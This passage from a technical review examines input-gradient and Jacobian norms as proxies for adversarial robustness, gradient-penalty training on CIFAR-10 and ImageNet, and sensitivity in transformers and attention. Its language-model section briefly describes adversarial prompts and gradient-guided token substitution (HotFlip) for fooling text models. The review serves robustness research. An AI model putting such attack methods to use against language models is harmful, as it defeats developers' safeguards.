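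Although a high norm is therefore a reason to distrust a prediction, a low norm isn't evidence that the prediction is right. Novak and colleagues thought the norm could help estimate confidence and choose which examples to label next, but both uses would miss confident mistakes. These mistakes also distort the average, because a network's mean Jacobian norm falls when an undecided prediction becomes a confident mistake.

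### On the training data and away from it

The choice of points matters as much as the choice of statistic. Novak and colleagues trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian norm along closed paths through the input space to see how it changes away from the data. Along paths through three training digits, the norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between, more so when the digits came from different classes. Along random paths, far from any digit, it stayed about the same.

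Derivative size has to rise somewhat between classes, because the probabilities switch from one class to the other. The network's confidence near the training digits also shrinks the softmax Jacobian there. But the edges of the network's linear regions were sparser near the training digits, and their positions don't depend on the softmax, so the network probably varies less there even before the softmax is applied.

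These paths are much longer than an adversarial perturbation, but the derivative can also grow over very short distances, as it did around the largest images that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested. An average over test images misses this growth because it measures the derivative only where a perturbation starts.

The derivative also differs between training and test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the average l1 norm of the loss gradient on both sets in experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After about 50 passes through the data, the norm fell steadily on the training images but rose on the test images. It also stopped depending on image size on the training images, but still grew like √d on the test images, where d is the input dimension. PGD training did not close the gap between the two sets. They suggest that networks tend to return to the large gradients they had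 at initialization when inputs are away from the training examples.

Part of the gap may come from the network's confidence rather than its steepness. Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap whose gradient has norm 10 at every image, and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.999. The norm of the loss gradient is then 10 times the probability of the wrong class. If every training image is classified correctly, the mean on the training set is 0.01. If 10% of test images are misclassified, the mean on the test set is about 1.0, a hundred times larger, although the logit gap is equally steep at every image. As the logits grow during further training, the training mean shrinks and the test mean grows. Confidence doesn't obviously explain why the effect of image size disappeared on the training data, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' explanation may also be partly right.

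A gradient norm measured on training images makes a network look more robust than it is. In the same experiments, networks also became more vulnerable to attack late in training, as the test loss rose. Stopping when the test loss was lowest gave networks that were slightly less accurate but considerably more robust.

### Predicting test loss with random noise

In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) measured sensitivity directly instead of using the Jacobian. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each test image, averaged the resulting changes in the logits over all classes, and took the variance of this average over images and noise. Computing this *output sensitivity* requires no labels or gradients.

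They trained several kinds of convolutional network, each on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of output sensitivity and test loss. The correlation was weaker among larger networks with test accuracies of up to 87%. The table gives the correlation of four measures with the test loss of those larger networks.

| | Measured on the logits | Measured after the softmax |
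|---|---|---|
| Output sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The measure that Novak and colleagues used ranks last in the comparison by Forouzesh and colleagues, who attribute this to the softmax because it gives confident mistakes a tiny derivative. Yet Novak and colleagues had found the Jacobian of the logits less predictive than that of the softmax output. The two studies used different kinds of network and also predicted different things. Forouzesh and colleagues predicted test loss, which, unlike accuracy, depends on the scale of the logits. The sensitivity they measured also depends on that scale, so a difference in scale alone can make sensitivity and test loss rise and fall together.

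Forouzesh and colleagues tested this with *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's logits by a constant so that its probabilities better match its accuracy. For a set of MNIST networks, the correlation between sensitivity and test loss was 0.96 before scaling and 0.84 after. The correlation between sensitivity and error rate was −0.76 before scaling, meaning that less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes, but only 0.09 after. Sensitivity predicted loss well in these networks, but it would have been a bad way to choose the most accurate one.

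The theoretical argument for the measure starts from the fact that the output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals its Jacobian multiplied by its input. If the Jacobian is large, the outputs are large too, and networks trained from different starting weights tend to disagree more on new inputs. When the training loss is close to zero, this disagreement accounts for most of the test loss. The derivation treats the weights as random and independent of the data, an approximation the paper calls crude.

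Averaging over the logits is a more serious problem for robustness. If one logit rises as much as another falls, the margin changes but the average does not. In the little network at (1, 0.8), the average of the two logits has gradient (0.5, 0.5), while the margin has gradient (3, −3). These vectors are perpendicular, so for small noise the measure responds only to the part of the noise that leaves the margin unchanged. Forouzesh and colleagues say they mean average-case robustness, but the measure could miss a change of decision even under ordinary noise.

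### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether measures computed on ordinary CIFAR-10 images can identify networks that lose little accuracy on corrupted ones. They trained three kinds of convolutional network with many settings and sorted the networks into 26 groups. They then used each measure to pick one network per group, aiming for the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. Scores range from 0, if the chosen network had the smallest drop in its group, to 1, if it had the largest.

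| How the network was picked | Mean score | Picks among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Low input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 65% |
| Low sharpness, scaled by how far training moved the weights | 0.132 | 58% |
| High accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 | 58% |
| At random | 0.394 | 20% |

*Sharpness* is the rise in loss from perturbing the weights instead of the input. Choosing a network by gradient norm is clearly better than choosing at random, but its lead over choosing by validation accuracy is within the uncertainty of the estimates. These results cover only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance. A small drop in accuracy can also come from low training accuracy, so the chosen network may not be the most accurate one on corrupted images.

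How well such measures rank networks also depends on how the networks differ. In one of the three architectures, many measures ranked networks with different learning rates no better than chance, but did better when the networks differed in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile these measures are, recommends treating them as diagnostics for comparing networks, not as tight guarantees.

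Nakai and colleagues do not extend their ranking to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness and flatter loss minima. However, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-2 depends mainly on a few parts of its input, a pattern that average sensitivity does not fully capture.

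### What an average can guarantee

An averaged derivative is useful for comparing similar networks and for roughly forecasting test error. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023) give a theoretical basis for the second use in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*. Their measure is the mean squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over the data. They prove that, with high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training examples with a margin below a chosen value, plus terms that shrink as the number of examples grows. One of these terms increases with the square root of their measure divided by the chosen margin. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the measure and the gap between training and test accuracy both rose during training.

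The theorem assumes that the data satisfy a *Poincaré inequality*, meaning that the variance of any function over the data is at most a constant times its mean squared gradient. A function with small gradients on the data therefore can't vary much across them. The inequality fails if the data come in separate pieces, because a function can be flat on each piece and still take different values on them. Munn and colleagues argue that images are connected, since one image can morph smoothly into another. But the robust classifier that Yang and colleagues constructed requires a gap between the classes, and the inequality can't hold for data with such a gap. So the theorem, which uses an average derivative to limit the error rate, can't apply to the same data as Yang and colleagues' proof that a perfectly accurate classifier can also be robust.

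Even where the theorem applies, it limits errors on new inputs drawn from the same distribution, not on inputs that someone has altered. Munn and colleagues illustrate how much an average can miss with a function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. If all the data lie outside the ramp, the derivative is zero at every data point, so its average is also zero, but the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

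The ramp can be arbitrarily steep. If it runs from 0 to 0.001, the data points are at −0.001 and 0.002, and the decision changes halfway up, then the mean, median and maximum of the derivative over the data are all zero. Yet moving either point slightly more than 0.0015 toward the other changes its predicted label.

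## Training networks to have small input derivatives

Training that penalizes large input derivatives could flatten a network's output at the training inputs but leave it steep right next to them, so that small perturbations still cause errors. Early experiments used attacks too weak to rule this out. Later experiments with stronger attacks found that the robustness is largely real, though usually somewhat less than adversarial training provides.

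### Double backpropagation

Let L(x) be the loss at a training input x, and g its gradient with respect to the input. The simplest penalized loss is

L(x) + λ‖g‖²,

averaged over the training data, where ‖g‖ is the l2 norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce this loss, the optimizer needs the derivative of ‖g‖² with respect to every weight. Since g is itself a derivative, this means differentiating twice, once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation does this in two backward passes. The first computes g, and the second differentiates through the operations of the first to find how each weight affects ‖g‖².

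As in the little network, training can shrink the loss gradient by enlarging the logits, without moving the decision boundary. This loophole does not work at misclassified inputs. If the correct class's logit is 1 below the other in a two-class network, multiplying both logits by 5 makes the loss gradient nearly seven times larger. The loophole therefore works best when the network classifies almost all its training data correctly.

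### The link to adversarial training

To first order, the worst perturbation δ of length ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. Suppose that training uses an equal mix of original and perturbed inputs, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with FGSM. The loss for one example is then

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ) ≈ ½ L(x) + ½ [L(x) + ε‖g‖∗] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖∗.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, adversarial training is equivalent to penalizing the norm of g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. FGSM training corresponds to a penalty on the l1 norm of g, and training on l2 perturbations to a penalty on its l2 norm. Training only on perturbed inputs gives the penalty a coefficient of ε, twice that for an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. The updates to the network's weights also agree to first order, even though adversarial training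 usually treats the perturbation δ as fixed during the update. Because δ already maximizes g·δ, small changes in δ don't affect g·δ to first order.

This result uses the norm itself, whereas double backpropagation uses its square. Finlay and Oberman derive the squared version from an adversary who can make a perturbation of any length t but has t²/(2c) subtracted from the gain. To first order, the net gain is t‖g‖∗ − t²/(2c), which is largest at t = c‖g‖∗, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖∗². A squared penalty therefore corresponds to longer perturbations at inputs where the gradient is larger. If the gradient can change by up to H per unit of distance, the factor c/2 grows to c/(2(1 − cH)), and the bound fails once cH reaches 1.

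When the loss is not close to linear around an input, one-step adversarial training and gradient penalties can fail in different ways. One-step adversarial training lowers the loss at the end of a single step, but the loss surface can curve so that the loss is still high at other nearby points, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. A gradient penalty reduces the slope only at the original input, so the loss can still rise steeply a short distance away.

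### Results on small images

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested double backpropagation as a defence on small convolutional networks that recognized handwritten digits, house numbers and printed letters. The paper computed FGSM perturbations on each network and tried them on all the others. The networks trained with double backpropagation resisted perturbations from other networks well, and at large radii they generally did better than FGSM-trained networks. However, they seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed on themselves, which is the more important test.

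Ross and Doshi-Velez checked for gradient masking by comparing the penalized networks with distilled networks, whose gradients often rounded to zero here too. When the attack instead used the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong label, the distilled networks had enormous gradients and the attack worked. The penalized networks had moderate gradients for both losses and gave the other classes small but nonzero probabilities. This is good evidence that their small gradients did not come from a saturated softmax, but it doesn't rule out flat spots around the data.

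Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian instead, which stops a network from lowering the penalty by becoming more confident. They started from the first-order distance to a tie, which is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient. The margin's gradient is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, so its norm is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm. The estimated distance is therefore at least

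m / (√2 ‖J‖F),

where m is the smallest lead over any rival. For K classes, the penalty needs K gradients per image. An earlier penalty by Hein and Andriushchenko, called cross-Lipschitz, compares the gradients of every pair of logits, which makes 45 pairs for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* later developed a cheaper way to compute the Jacobian penalty.

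Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. They measured robustness by the length of DeepFool's perturbations as a share of the length of the image. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Average DeepFool perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 88.9% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 88.6% | 1.43% |
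| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 88.9% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 89.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 88.5% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance without reducing accuracy. But the adversarial training in this comparison was an early kind that hardly changed the distance, so the table does not show that the penalty works better than PGD training. The other two attacks were FGSM and one that changes a few pixels, and neither is a strong test for masking.

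Their measurements on MNIST also show that a smaller derivative can overstate the gain in robustness. The penalty made the average Frobenius norm 4.4 times smaller, but the perturbations DeepFool found became only 1.7 times longer. The penalty may have shrunk the margins as well, since smaller logits have smaller derivatives. The norm also grew faster away from the data. In the penalized network it was 75% higher at the perturbed images than at the originals, compared with 34% higher in the ordinary network.

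Finlay and Oberman used stronger attacks and a cheaper penalty. They replaced the second backward pass with a finite difference:

‖g‖² ≈ [(L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h]²,

where d is the gradient direction scaled to length 1 and h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. Once an ordinary backward pass has found d, the method holds d fixed and differentiates the right-hand side as it would any other loss. On CIFAR-10 this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The difference also includes some of the curvature between x and x + hd, so the penalty discourages steepness a short way from the input too. For perturbations limited in l∞, they used a version of the formula that penalizes the l1 norm.

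| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unperturbed accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Squared l1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step PGD at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

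Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training and put the gap at about 5 points. That figure is correct for the PGD network trained at 2/255, which beat the stronger penalty on every reported measure except training time. The network trained at 8/255 led by nearly 13 points at that radius, but it lost much more accuracy on unperturbed images.

They also claim, with fairly good evidence, that the penalty doesn't cause masking. For each of 1,000 images, they kept the shortest perturbation found by any of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. PGD found the shortest for most images, which suggests that the gradients were still useful to an attacker. The results were much weaker on ImageNet, where the correct label was among the network's top five guesses for only about 4% of images at 8/255. That network had an l2 penalty, which does not match an l∞ attack.

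### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training. They first compared existing networks on 10,000 ImageNet images. Two of the networks were Swin Transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information among patches within small windows. The table gives the average l1 norm of the loss gradient for all images, for those on which a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 failed, and for those on which it succeeded.

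| Network | Training | AutoAttack accuracy | All images | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.2% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.6% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

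The robust networks have gradients 50 to 100 times smaller, but the comparison between individual images is less convincing. The averages are consistent only if the last column includes images that the network misclassified before any attack. In the adversarially trained Swin-B, these make up more than half of that column, and misclassified images tend to have large loss gradients anyway. In the first row, PGD failed on about 25 images with an average gradient norm of 0.03, but AutoAttack found an error near each of them, so their tiny gradients were a sign of masking.

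Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B on unperturbed images alone, with the loss

0.8 L(x) + 1.2 (ε/σ)‖g‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixels before they enter the network. The term (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is the first-order estimate of the worst rise in loss at 4/255. Because its weight is one and a half times that of L, the method is equivalent, to first order, to training only on one-step perturbations of 6/255. Both this network and the adversarially trained one in the next table started from the same kind of pretrained network and trained for 100 passes through the data.

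| Training of Swin-B | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| l1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD adversarial training with 63% of the computation. The gap was 4.5 points at that radius and 0.4 at 1/255, as expected of a first-order method. The gap may have shrunk partly because adversarial training used a radius of 4/255, and it might have done better at 1/255 if it had used that radius. Under 100-step PGD at radii up to 32/255, the gap stayed below 10 points.

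Masking is unlikely to explain these results. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success by only 0.02 points. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than a direct attack, leaving accuracy at 63.6% versus 54% under 100-step PGD. Accuracy also fell smoothly toward zero as the radius grew. By contrast, FGSM training with random starts collapsed partway through, and at one point the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under PGD.

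A smaller test on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, a penalized network was 39.6% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 42.1% accurate. But the penalized network was more accurate on unperturbed images, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%.

### Why flat inputs had flat surroundings

The penalty applied only at the images themselves, but it also made the network much less curved around them. The table gives averages for the three Swin-B networks. The last column shows the departure from linearity that ELLE penalizes, measured for points within 4/255 of the image.

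| Training | l2 norm of gradient | Spectral norm of Hessian | Squared departure from a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 1,000,000 | 0.0036 |
| l1 gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.000019 |
| Three-step PGD | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.000008 |

The two robust networks have the same average gradient norm and nearly the same curvature at the original images, yet their robust accuracies differ by 4.5 points. As Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images toward their PGD-perturbed versions, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalized network. They suggest that this network overfits to unperturbed images, a mild form of the flat-spot problem.

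These measurements also do not guarantee robustness at 4/255, and the evidence for robustness comes from the attacks. Changing every input value by 4/255 moves a 224 × 224 colour image by an l2 distance of about 6.1. With a Hessian norm of 0.79, curvature alone could then raise the loss by about 15.

Applying the penalty at points other than the original images had small effects. Moving it to images with Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Fine-tuning the adversarially trained network with a penalty at perturbed images gave a robust accuracy of 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training alone. Jakubovitz and Giryes had found the penalty less effective at perturbed images than at the originals, but they used much smaller networks and weaker attacks.

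### The failure with ReLU

The Swin networks use smooth activations, whereas earlier penalties were applied to networks with ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that this is why those penalties did poorly on ImageNet. To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. They briefly retrained every version, including the ReLU one, and then trained each with either the penalty or three-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

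| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but only by 1 point with adversarial training.

A single unit shows why ReLU makes the penalty hard to optimize. Suppose the output is ReLU(2x + b), with x = 1 and b = −1.9. The input to the ReLU is 0.1, so the unit is on and the slope with respect to x is 2. Lowering b by slightly more than 0.1 would reduce the slope to zero. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, so double backpropagation gives a zero gradient for b from the penalty. If softplus replaces ReLU, the slope is 1.05 and its derivative with respect to b is about 0.5, so gradient descent on the penalty lowers b.

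This result could mean that small derivatives don't protect ReLU networks, or that training failed to find ReLU networks with both small derivatives and good accuracy. The second explanation fits better, because this network lost most of its accuracy even on unperturbed images. A network would count against the derivative as a proxy if it had small gradients and good accuracy but no robustness. Even with smooth activations, training with the penalty could collapse if the learning rate started too high or did not adapt to each weight, so a training setup tuned for ReLU might have done better.

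Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ordinary ReLUs and still gained considerable robustness from a gradient penalty. Their finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, so it can capture the effect of a ReLU switching on or off between them, which may have helped. CIFAR-10 is also a much easier task than ImageNet. The safest conclusion is that double backpropagation at the strength needed on ImageNet works poorly with ReLU. For smooth networks and small radii, the ImageNet results support using derivative size as a proxy for robustness, because training directly lowered the derivative and robustness increased.

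### The direction of the gradient

Robust networks also have gradients that look more like the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the strength of the edges at each pixel with the size of the loss gradient there. On a logarithmic scale, the average correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust ones. The ordinary network was most sensitive in flat areas of the image, while the robust networks were most sensitive along edges.

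They then trained a network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edge map. The alignment loss uses the cosine between the two, so it depends on the gradient's direction but not its length. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.8% on unperturbed images. They conclude that image-like gradients directly cause robustness.

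That conclusion is too strong. A network trained to align only the absolute values of its gradient with the edges had gradients that looked like the image, but it was not robust. Its gradients had the right size at each pixel but often changed sign between neighboring pixels. An edge map has no negative values, so aligning the signed gradient with it also discourages these sign changes, and the smoother gradient may explain the gain in robustness. The loss could also have made the gradient smaller as a side effect. A third version, which aligned the loss gradient, failed to train.

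The study also found that adversarially trained networks had many more near-zero derivatives in the green channel than in red or blue, a difference that remains unexplained. Doubling the penalty on green slightly reduced both accuracy and robustness.

Image-like gradients also don't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers, including two from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

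### Accuracy costs and the position in 2026

On ImageNet, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by 6.4 points, and adversarial training lowered it by 7.0. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, while lowering the weight of the ordinary loss to match, increased robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered unperturbed accuracy by about another 1.5 points. These drops are typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found an average drop of 8.5 points.

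The best robust accuracy on ImageNet has changed little since 2024. Bunzel took the networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Its top ImageNet entry, a modified Swin-L from 2024, has 62.1% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 78.8% accuracy on unperturbed images. No network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024.

Reznik and colleagues also re-tested the networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had released, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The Swin-B scored 53.1% under AutoAttack, within sampling error of the original result. The larger Swin-L scored 55.5%, while an adversarially trained Swin-L with almost the same unperturbed accuracy scored 62.3% on the same images. Reznik and colleagues do not specify whether the released Swin-L used the same penalty. If it did, the gap to adversarial training did not close as the network grew.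 The re-test confirms that the released weights are robust, but it is still unknown whether the training method works as well for other groups.

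## Transformers and language models

Gradient penalties worked on vision transformers, whose input pixels can change by very small amounts. A language model's input consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and tokens can't change by very small amounts. The model first converts each token to a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Its output is a differentiable function of the embeddings, so input gradients still exist. But nearly all the points close to an embedding belong to no token, so a person who can only type text can't reach them.

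Text models are still easy to disrupt. In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) describe transformers as highly sensitive to small changes such as synonym swaps. Attackers also write adversarial prompts, which lead a language model to produce output its developers tried to prevent.

### Estimating the effect of a substitution

Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of its replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. To first order, the substitution changes the loss by

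g·(e′ − e).

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for single characters. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet, and subtracts the derivative for the old character from the derivative for the new one. For a network that looks up embeddings, this gives the same number as the formula above.

The estimate saves a lot of computation. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, testing every single-token substitution exactly takes about 5 million runs of the network, while one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all of them. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same shortcut to estimate how much each token in an answer adds to the score from a reward model, a network that rates answers.

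The small network can serve as an example if we treat its two inputs as the embedding of one token. At (1, 0.8) the margin is 0.6 and its gradient is (3, −3). The table compares three possible replacements for the token.

| Replacement's embedding | Distance | Estimated change in margin | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.14 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| (0.4, 1.2) | 0.72 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| (−1, 0.2) | 2.09 | −4.2 | −2.0 |

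The estimate is exact for the nearest replacement but more than twice the true value for the farthest. It also ranks the last two replacements in the wrong order, so an attacker who relied on it would pick the less harmful of the two.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their attack on a character-level classifier of news articles. The attack changed at most 10% of the characters and produced confident errors (a probability of at least 0.9 on a wrong class) for more than 90% of the articles. Training on flipped characters reduced the success rate of a similar attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on worst-case noise added to the embeddings reduced it only to 87.4%. The comparison favours training on flipped characters, because the test used the same kind of change, but it suggests that resistance to small movements around an embedding carries over only partly to real character substitutions.

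Replacing whole words raises a further problem because it often changes the meaning. A sentiment classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, along with some other restrictions. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

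### How accurate the estimate is

An attack can succeed with a rough estimate, so these success rates don't show how accurate the estimates were. *ADAPT* (2026) compared them with true changes in loss while searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Among replacements drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher included more real improvements. But the ranking favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued some others that lowered the loss.

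Interpretability research on a related problem gives more precise figures. In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace one of its internal activations with the activation from another prompt, and measure how the output changes. *Attribution patching* estimates that change from a gradient, using the same formula with activations in place of embeddings. Here too, the original and replacement activations may be far apart.

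In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects, a correlation of about 0.52, and were typically about double the true size. They still found important connections better than an established search method. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and true effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, so an estimate that works in one transformer may be useless in another.

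Attention is one source of error in linear estimates. Each token takes in information from the others, with weights given by a softmax over a set of scores. *AtP* (2024) shows that a linear approximation is especially poor when the softmax is saturated, so attribution patching can miss real effects. If a token has an attention weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 7, the linear estimate of the new weight is 0.008, but the true value is 0.52. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that, in general, a small weight w becomes large only once the score has moved by about log(1/w), which is 6.9 here. *AtP* corrects the error by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

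Other corrections deal with curvature. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term and a smaller remainder, and computes the quadratic term with one Hessian-vector product. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found large errors in GPT-2 and instead measures some of the effects directly. Both corrections add computation, and the main attraction of attribution patching is that it requires little.

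### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant would limit the effect of a substitution however far apart the two embeddings are. But Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a xᵢxⱼ), where a is a fixed nonzero number, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the tokens. If xᵢ = 0, every score is zero and all n tokens get the same weight. The derivative of this output with respect to xᵢ is then

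a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

The variance can be as large as we like, so the derivative has no upper limit. For example, with a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative for the first token is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10, and 6,667 when s = 100. The derivative is unbounded because the scores are products of two inputs, so one token's value determines how much the scores change when another token changes. The softmax alone is not the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

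The derivative here can be large even when the output can't move far. With s = 10, the derivative implies that raising the first token from 0 to 1 increases its output by 67. The true increase is 10, because the output is an average and can't exceed the largest token.

In practice, the inputs to attention are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, note that a transformer's normalization layers rescale each token before or after attention, which keeps its length below some limit R. They proved that, for n tokens of length at most a fixed R, the l2 Lipschitz constant of one attention head grows no faster than √n.

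They also proved that this rate can't be improved at realistic sequence lengths. If many tokens give nearly all their attention to the same token, moving that token a small distance moves about n outputs by the same distance, so the combined change is √n times as large. At the other extreme, if all the tokens are identical and attention averages them, the derivative has a spectral norm of 1 regardless of the text's length.

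Real text falls between these cases. Castin and colleagues measured the spectral norm of the Jacobian of attention layers in BERT, an early text-reading transformer, on passages of up to 100 tokens. The norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it about doubled when a passage was 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, it grew as √n. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors also got larger in longer passages.

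These results cover single attention layers. A bound for a whole transformer also has to include the normalization layers, and Brau and colleagues note that the usual kind amplifies changes without limit as the numbers in a token's vector become equal. Bounds that hold only near a given input are more useful. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derived such a bound, which depends on how a layer distributes its attention, and turned it into a training penalty. Havens, Araujo and colleagues used another local analysis, in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, to obtain usable robustness certificates for vision transformers. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

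### Transformers trained with a Lipschitz limit

Changing the architecture can also ensure that a global Lipschitz constant exists. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in the attention scores with a negative squared distance. For l2 changes, their bound still grows slightly faster than √n. *LipShiFT* (Menon and colleagues, 2025) adapts a vision transformer that, much like LipNeXt, shifts features between positions instead of using attention.

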